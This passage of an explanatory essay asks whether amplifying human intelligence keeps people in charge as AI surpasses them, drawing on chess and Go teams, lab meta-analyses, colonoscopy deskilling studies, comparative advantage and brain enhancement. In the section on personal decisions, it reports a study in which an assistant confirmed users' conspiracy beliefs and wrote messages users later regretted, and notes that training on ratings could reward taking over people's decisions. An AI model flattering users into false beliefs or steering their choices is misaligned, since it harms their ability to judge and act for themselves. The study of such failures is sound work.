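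The most straightforward response is to deny that intelligence affects how much a being's suffering matters. A superintelligence then couldn't use humans' lower intelligence to justify dismissing their pain, nor could people dismiss a pig's pain for that reason. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and many of these animals live in conditions that would be hard to defend if their suffering counted equally. Of the possible responses, this one requires the greatest change in how people live. Even under this principle, digital minds with stronger interests than humans could have a better claim to the same resources.

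## Whether amplified human intelligence preserves human agency

If the danger comes from a gap in intelligence, people could try to narrow it by becoming more capable. Intelligence amplification means increasing a person's ability to think and act. It takes three forms: tools that help people think, such as writing and calculators; teams in which a person and a computer share a task; and changes to the brain itself, for example through genes or implants. All three may improve people's results, but better results alone wouldn't preserve their agency, which is their ability to form their own aims, decide by their own judgement and put their decisions into effect.

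### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, suggested in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that people could amplify intelligence much as engines amplify muscle power. He saw problem-solving as selecting the right answer from many possible ones. An engineer who has time to examine only a hundred bridge designs could write down what makes a bridge good and have a machine select from a million designs using those criteria.

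J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, imagined a closer partnership between people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He recorded his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do this work while people set goals, formed hypotheses and judged the results. He accepted that machines might eventually think better without people, and guessed that the partnership might last 10 years or 500.

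Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) that people's abilities depend on their language, tools, methods and training working together. To show how much a tool matters, he tied a brick to a pencil and tried to write with it. Writing became so slow that people with only such pencils would presumably have kept fewer records and organised their thoughts differently.

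In all three accounts, people choose the aims and machines help achieve them. The difficulty comes when a machine is also better at making the judgments that Licklider left to people.

### Better results without deciding

Suppose Maria approves loans for a bank, and the bank gives her a program that recommends whether to grant each one. The program is correct on 90 applications in 100, and Maria alone would be correct on 70. If she accepts every recommendation, she gets 20 more right, but her own judgment no longer affects who gets a loan.

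Using her own judgement may make her results worse. If she overrules the program on ten loans, and it was wrong about three and right about seven, she corrects three mistakes and makes seven new ones, so the number of correct decisions falls from 90 to 86. On a yes-or-no question, overruling the program helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases where she does so. As the program improves, she has fewer mistakes to find, and a bank that cared only about correct decisions would soon tell her to stop looking for them.

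People can let a machine decide some things without losing their agency. A passenger who tells a taxi driver to go to the station has made the decision that matters to her, even if the driver chooses every turn. Maria would also keep some agency if she set the bank's lending policy, for instance by accepting more risk to help new businesses, and could check that the program followed it. We can test whether someone is really deciding by asking whether the outcome would have been different if they had wanted something else.

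### Chess players and their computers

Chess players were among the first to try human-machine teams. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier without computers. Kasparov later wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

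In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. Several grandmasters entered with strong computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three computers. The two were good at comparing the programs' suggestions and choosing which positions to examine more deeply. Garry Kasparov wrote that Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with an ordinary laptop.

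The amateurs were already contributing something other than chess skill, since many of their rivals were far better players. As engines improved, supervising them became less useful too. Correspondence chess still lets players use engines and think about a move for days, and nearly every top-level game is now a draw. Players choose openings and decide where to spend computing time, but they can seldom improve on the engine's move. Engines can beat a grandmaster while a knight down, so a grandmaster's advice is unlikely to improve their play much. The period when a good team could clearly beat the best engine seems to have lasted about twenty years at most, close to the lower end of Licklider's range.

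### Teams in the laboratory

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether the same is true outside chess by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system and the two together did at the same task. On average across 370 comparisons, teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

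| Results included | Team compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or images | +0.19 (may be chance) |

One of the experiments shows why it matters whether people or the AI are better at a task alone. An AI system was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judged 55 per cent of the reviews correctly alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept its every suggestion. They identified 81 per cent of the birds correctly alone and 90 per cent with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

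They think teams did better at creative tasks because such tasks combine original ideas with routine work that a machine can do. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments assigned people and machines separate parts of the task in advance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no detectable difference on average, which is discouraging for anyone who hoped explanations would help people stay in charge.

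The results varied widely between experiments, and the analysis left out tasks that a person or machine could do only with the other's help. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the experiments predate today's leading language models and mostly tested systems that sort things into categories.

A later study suggests that the problem persists with newer models. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on knowledge, reading long documents and spotting deception. The model was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of the people was right 49.9 per cent of the time. Choosing between their answers based on how confident each side was raised the score only to 69.3 per cent.

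People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so someone who always knew which answer to believe could have scored about 78 per cent. But the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence did little to help identify those questions.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two best answers, with reasons, on the questions it was least sure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the model's 37.7. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but by only 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could be chance. So people mostly accepted good advice but didn't catch mistakes, and supervising an AI system requires catching them. Breaking the questions into smaller parts helped with long documents but not with deception.

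The participants were ordinary people recruited online, and experts might have caught more mistakes. On one of the deception tests, people without help scored slightly higher than the model, at 83.3 per cent against 81.7 per cent. But much stronger models than GPT-5-mini now exist, and they would presumably make fewer mistakes for people to catch.

Teams of people and AI have done better at managing stock. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a conventional program suggested how much to order, a language model revised the suggestion and a person made the final decision. These teams scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of two smaller combinations, the program with the person and the program with the language model.

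*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) suggests that a team's success depends partly on how well each partner can tell when it is likely to be wrong. A partner that can tell when it is unsure can let the other decide. In tests with images, combining a person's answers with a program's improved accuracy by 2.1 per cent when the two were similar in this ability, and by 5.8 per cent when they differed most.

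Designers can also adapt the AI to the person. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) describes a system that switches between two models, one that tends to agree with people and one that makes up for their weaknesses. Team accuracy was up to 9 per cent higher than with a standard model, although each of the two models was less accurate than the standard one. Agreement builds trust, so people are more likely to listen when the system corrects them. This helps if the corrections are good, but a company could use the same method to make people accept advice that serves its own interests.

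All these experiments measured results rather than agency, so Maria would have counted as a success if she had taken part and accepted everything an excellent program told her.

### What Go players learned

Someone who learns from a machine can keep using what they learned after the machine is switched off. Go is a good place to look for this because programs overtook the best players suddenly and people keep records of professional games.

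Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any person, to estimate how good each move was. The quality of play improved comparatively little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and other very strong programs followed.

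There is good evidence that players understood some of what they were copying and did not just memorise the programs' moves. About 60 per cent of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Players also improved later in the game, when nearly every position is new, and in their replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's choice.

Go players also became better at original play. Before AlphaGo, the first move that made a game different from all earlier games was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, on a scale based on the chance of winning. Afterwards it was about 0.09 points worse.

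Yet players' openings became more alike. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, looked at the first eight moves in each corner of the board, for which players have developed standard patterns over centuries. The most popular pattern of the AI era had almost never appeared before 2017, but soon made up 18.7 per cent of all those played. The combined share of each year's four most popular patterns rose from between 8 and 13 per cent to 37 per cent. Players abandoned many traditional openings, but most chose the same few new ones.

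The strongest players changed most. Choi and colleagues think this is because a program shows which move is better without explaining why, and a strong player is more likely to work out the reason. If so, the people furthest behind machines may find it hardest to learn from them.

According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals now train with KataGo every day and copy its moves instead of developing their own style. The top-ranked player matches the AI's choice more than 37 per cent of the time. That figure alone isn't evidence of copying, because about 40 per cent of the professional moves Shin and colleagues examined matched KataGo's choice, and most of the period they covered was before AlphaGo.

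Players still decide every move in a tournament, because the rules forbid consulting a program during the game. They now spend less time on the opening, which they have studied with a program beforehand, and more on later stages that they can't prepare for in the same way.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach people a machine's chess ideas directly. The researchers searched the internal calculations of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, for ideas that were missing from human games but that another program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions.

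The experiment had only four players, few positions and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or luck. The researchers also chose ideas that looked teachable, so the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can't learn. But it does show that even grandmasters can learn from a program without anyone knowing in advance what there is to learn.

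### Doctors without their software

People who rely on a machine may also lose skills they already had. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study, published by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. They followed 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced a program that points out possible growths, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

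In the three months before the centres introduced the program, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these unassisted examinations. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4 per cent. If the program caused the whole decline, then in about one examination in 17 the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found. But differences between the two groups of patients, the time of year or some other change at the centres may have contributed. The study covered 1,443 examinations in one country.

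A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without a detection program, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp (a growth) of at least five millimetres.

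| Doctors | Before the program | With the program | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The program helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Some of the improvement seems to remain in the last column, but it disappears after adjusting for differences between the patients. The inexperienced doctors therefore neither learned much from the program nor lost anything by using it.

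The experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with the program than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial also can't rule out a moderate loss of skill among them, because their odds of finding a polyp after the program was removed could plausibly have been anywhere from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher than before. In Poland, the odds were an estimated 31 per cent lower, with a wide margin of error. The Polish result is therefore early evidence of a loss of skill, which the Norwegian trial weakens but doesn't refute.

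### Handing over personal decisions

Losing a skill doesn't always reduce someone's agency. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. A doctor who can't find growths without a program is in a worse position, because she can't tell when the program has missed one.

By one definition, people are disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. Suppose someone cares about a forest that a developer wants to clear. An AI assistant might wrongly convince her that it is only scrubland, or persuade her to care less about it. It could also write her letter to the council and misrepresent her views.

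Sharma and colleagues looked for such problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They couldn't see what users did afterwards, so they mainly counted conversations that could lead to disempowerment. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In some of these, Claude enthusiastically confirmed that relatives or intelligence services were conspiring against the user. At a hundred million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations.

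The risk was highest in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users had Claude write all their romantic messages, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending each one. About one conversation in 5,600 showed signs that a user had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Some of these users regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me".

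People gave conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them more favourable ratings than average. They rated conversations poorly when they had acted on the advice and regretted it, but favourably when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that trained its assistant to get good ratings could therefore teach it to take over people's decisions. However, one of the models that Anthropic uses to judge replies during training neither encouraged nor discouraged such behaviour much when researchers tested it.

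In a separate sample of rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This might be because Claude changed, because different people left ratings, or because users became more willing to discuss their problems.

Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, and they used Claude models to classify the conversations, so the rates are rough. The rates also cover only one company's assistant, and they come from single conversations, which can't show whether someone became more dependent over several months. A comparison with human advice would help, since people asked friends to write their love letters before chatbots existed, and friends also encourage each other's suspicions. The study shows that some people hand over decisions they would rather have made themselves, but not that they do so more often than they would without AI.

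### Why the human should cook

People might still have work even if machines were better at everything. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The less productive country should make whatever it is least bad at, which is its comparative advantage.

Suppose an hour of machine time can produce 100 reports or 50 meals, and an hour of human work can produce one report or two meals. To make two meals, the machine has to give up four reports, while the human gives up only one. So if the human makes those two meals and the machine uses the time for reports, they produce just as many meals and three more reports, even though the machine cooks 25 times as fast.

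This is a sound argument for trading with someone less capable, but it doesn't guarantee a good wage. The machine takes 0.04 hours to make two meals, which is what a person makes in an hour. If anyone can add machine-hours at a cost of c each, nobody has to pay a person more than 0.04c for an hour of cooking. That limits the person's wage to $4 an hour if a machine-hour costs $100, and to 20 cents if it costs $5.

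The cook can earn more while machines are scarce. If customers pay $1 a report and there are too few machines to write all the reports they want, an hour of machine time is worth $100, even if it costs only $5 to run. The cook can then earn up to $4. As companies add machines, the price of machine time falls towards $5, and the cook's wage falls too.

Low wages needn't mean poverty if prices also fall. In the example, an hour's pay always buys about two meals, because cheaper machine time makes meals cheaper too. But the cook also needs housing, and land could become more expensive if data centres compete for it. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about three million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts as well as ever, but most no longer earned enough to cover their feed and stabling.

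Unlike horses, people can own shares in the machines and vote for a government that taxes them. Some customers will also pay extra for a meal cooked by a person. The limit of 0.04c applies only when customers don't care who does the work, so live music and nursing might still pay well.

Comparative advantage is even less reassuring about power. It assumes that the stronger side will trade for what it wants instead of taking it. The East India Company traded in Bengal for about a century before it began to rule there. The cook would also have little bargaining power, since her customers could replace an hour of her work for 0.04c. Gradual disempowerment could therefore happen even while everyone gained from trade.

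### Embryos and implants

More intelligent people would need less help from machines and might be better at noticing the machines' mistakes. Changing the brain could therefore avoid some of the problems with human-machine teams, but the available methods are weak and slow.

Parents who use IVF can already choose between embryos based partly on genetic tests that add up the small effects of many genes. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the highest-scoring embryo would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points compared with the parents' average embryo. Some companies now claim six points or more, but the children are too young for anyone to check this against adult test scores. Creating more embryos helps only a little, since going from five to ten raises the average gain by about a third.

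The experts surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, the year a child conceived in October 2026 will turn 20. Machines can also improve much faster than people. AlphaZero overtook the best existing chess engine after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. Its developers could then have copied the trained system as often as they liked, whereas embryo selection has to be repeated for each child.

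Brain implants work in adults, but most are meant to restore lost abilities. Elon Musk's Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024, and the company says about 20 people had one by early 2026. They are paralysed, and the implant lets them move a computer cursor by thinking about it. In a 2024 trial at the University of California, Davis, a man whose illness had made his speech very hard to understand received an implant that turned his attempts to speak into text. About 97 per cent of the words were correct.

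A 2018 experiment by Robert Hampson and colleagues may be the closest thing to an enhancement. They recorded epilepsy patients' brain activity during a memory task, then stimulated the patients' brains with patterns based on successful attempts. The patients' scores improved by about 35 per cent. No published trial has shown that an implant makes a healthy person better at reasoning.

A faster connection to a computer might not do much to preserve human agency. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people make choices at only about ten bits per second, whether they are typing or playing video games. If thought itself sets this limit, an implant that delivered a million bits per second would mostly give its user information they had no time to think about.

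An implant also gives its maker some power over the user. Around 2020 the company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants, which had given more than 350 blind people limited vision. If an implant broke, its user might have nobody to repair it. Someone who depended on a company's software to reason would have even more to lose.

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless favour making people more intelligent. Slow progress matters less to them because they want governments to halt the development of superintelligence first. They think today's researchers are far from knowing how to align such a system, and that much more intelligent people might have a better chance, partly because they might recognise a bad plan before trying it. Enhanced people would also start with human feelings, which nobody knows how to put reliably into a machine.

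This makes sense only if the halt lasts long enough. Two or three IQ points per child wouldn't produce the people they have in mind, so researchers would need much better methods and perhaps decades to use them. Enhanced people might also try to rule everyone else, and starting with human feelings doesn't guarantee that they won't, as Stalin showed.

### Keeping the decision

People with better tools can keep making their own decisions only if they have their own aims before they ask for advice. The woman who cares about the forest could write down what she wants to tell the council, ask an assistant to improve the wording, and compare its letter with her notes. If she instead asks it what to think and accepts the first answer, she has nothing to compare that answer with.

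People also need a way to tell when the machine is wrong. Doctors can keep their skills by working without the program from time to time, but this may harm patients if inexperienced doctors miss more polyps without it. Practising on recorded examinations would be safer. When even experts can't find the mistakes, people need an independent check, such as a second system from another company or a result they can observe for themselves.

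To use her right to overrule the program, Maria also needs the bank to carry out her decisions and not punish her for every mistake. She needs enough time to think about each loan, and the bank has to be able to operate without the program.

Competition makes human agency harder to preserve. If Maria's bank makes four fewer correct decisions in every hundred because she uses her own judgement, a rival that simply follows the program will make more money. Go players avoid this problem because tournaments ban everyone from consulting programs, so players who think for themselves aren't at a disadvantage. Governments could likewise require human decisions on matters such as criminal verdicts or the use of nuclear weapons, but they would have to enforce the rule against everyone who might gain by breaking it.

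Such rules lead to more avoidable mistakes as machines improve. People may accept four extra mistakes in a hundred to keep making their own decisions, but probably not forty, especially if the mistakes kill people. The rules lead to fewer extra mistakes when the decision depends mainly on what people want, such as how much risk Maria's bank should take to help new businesses.
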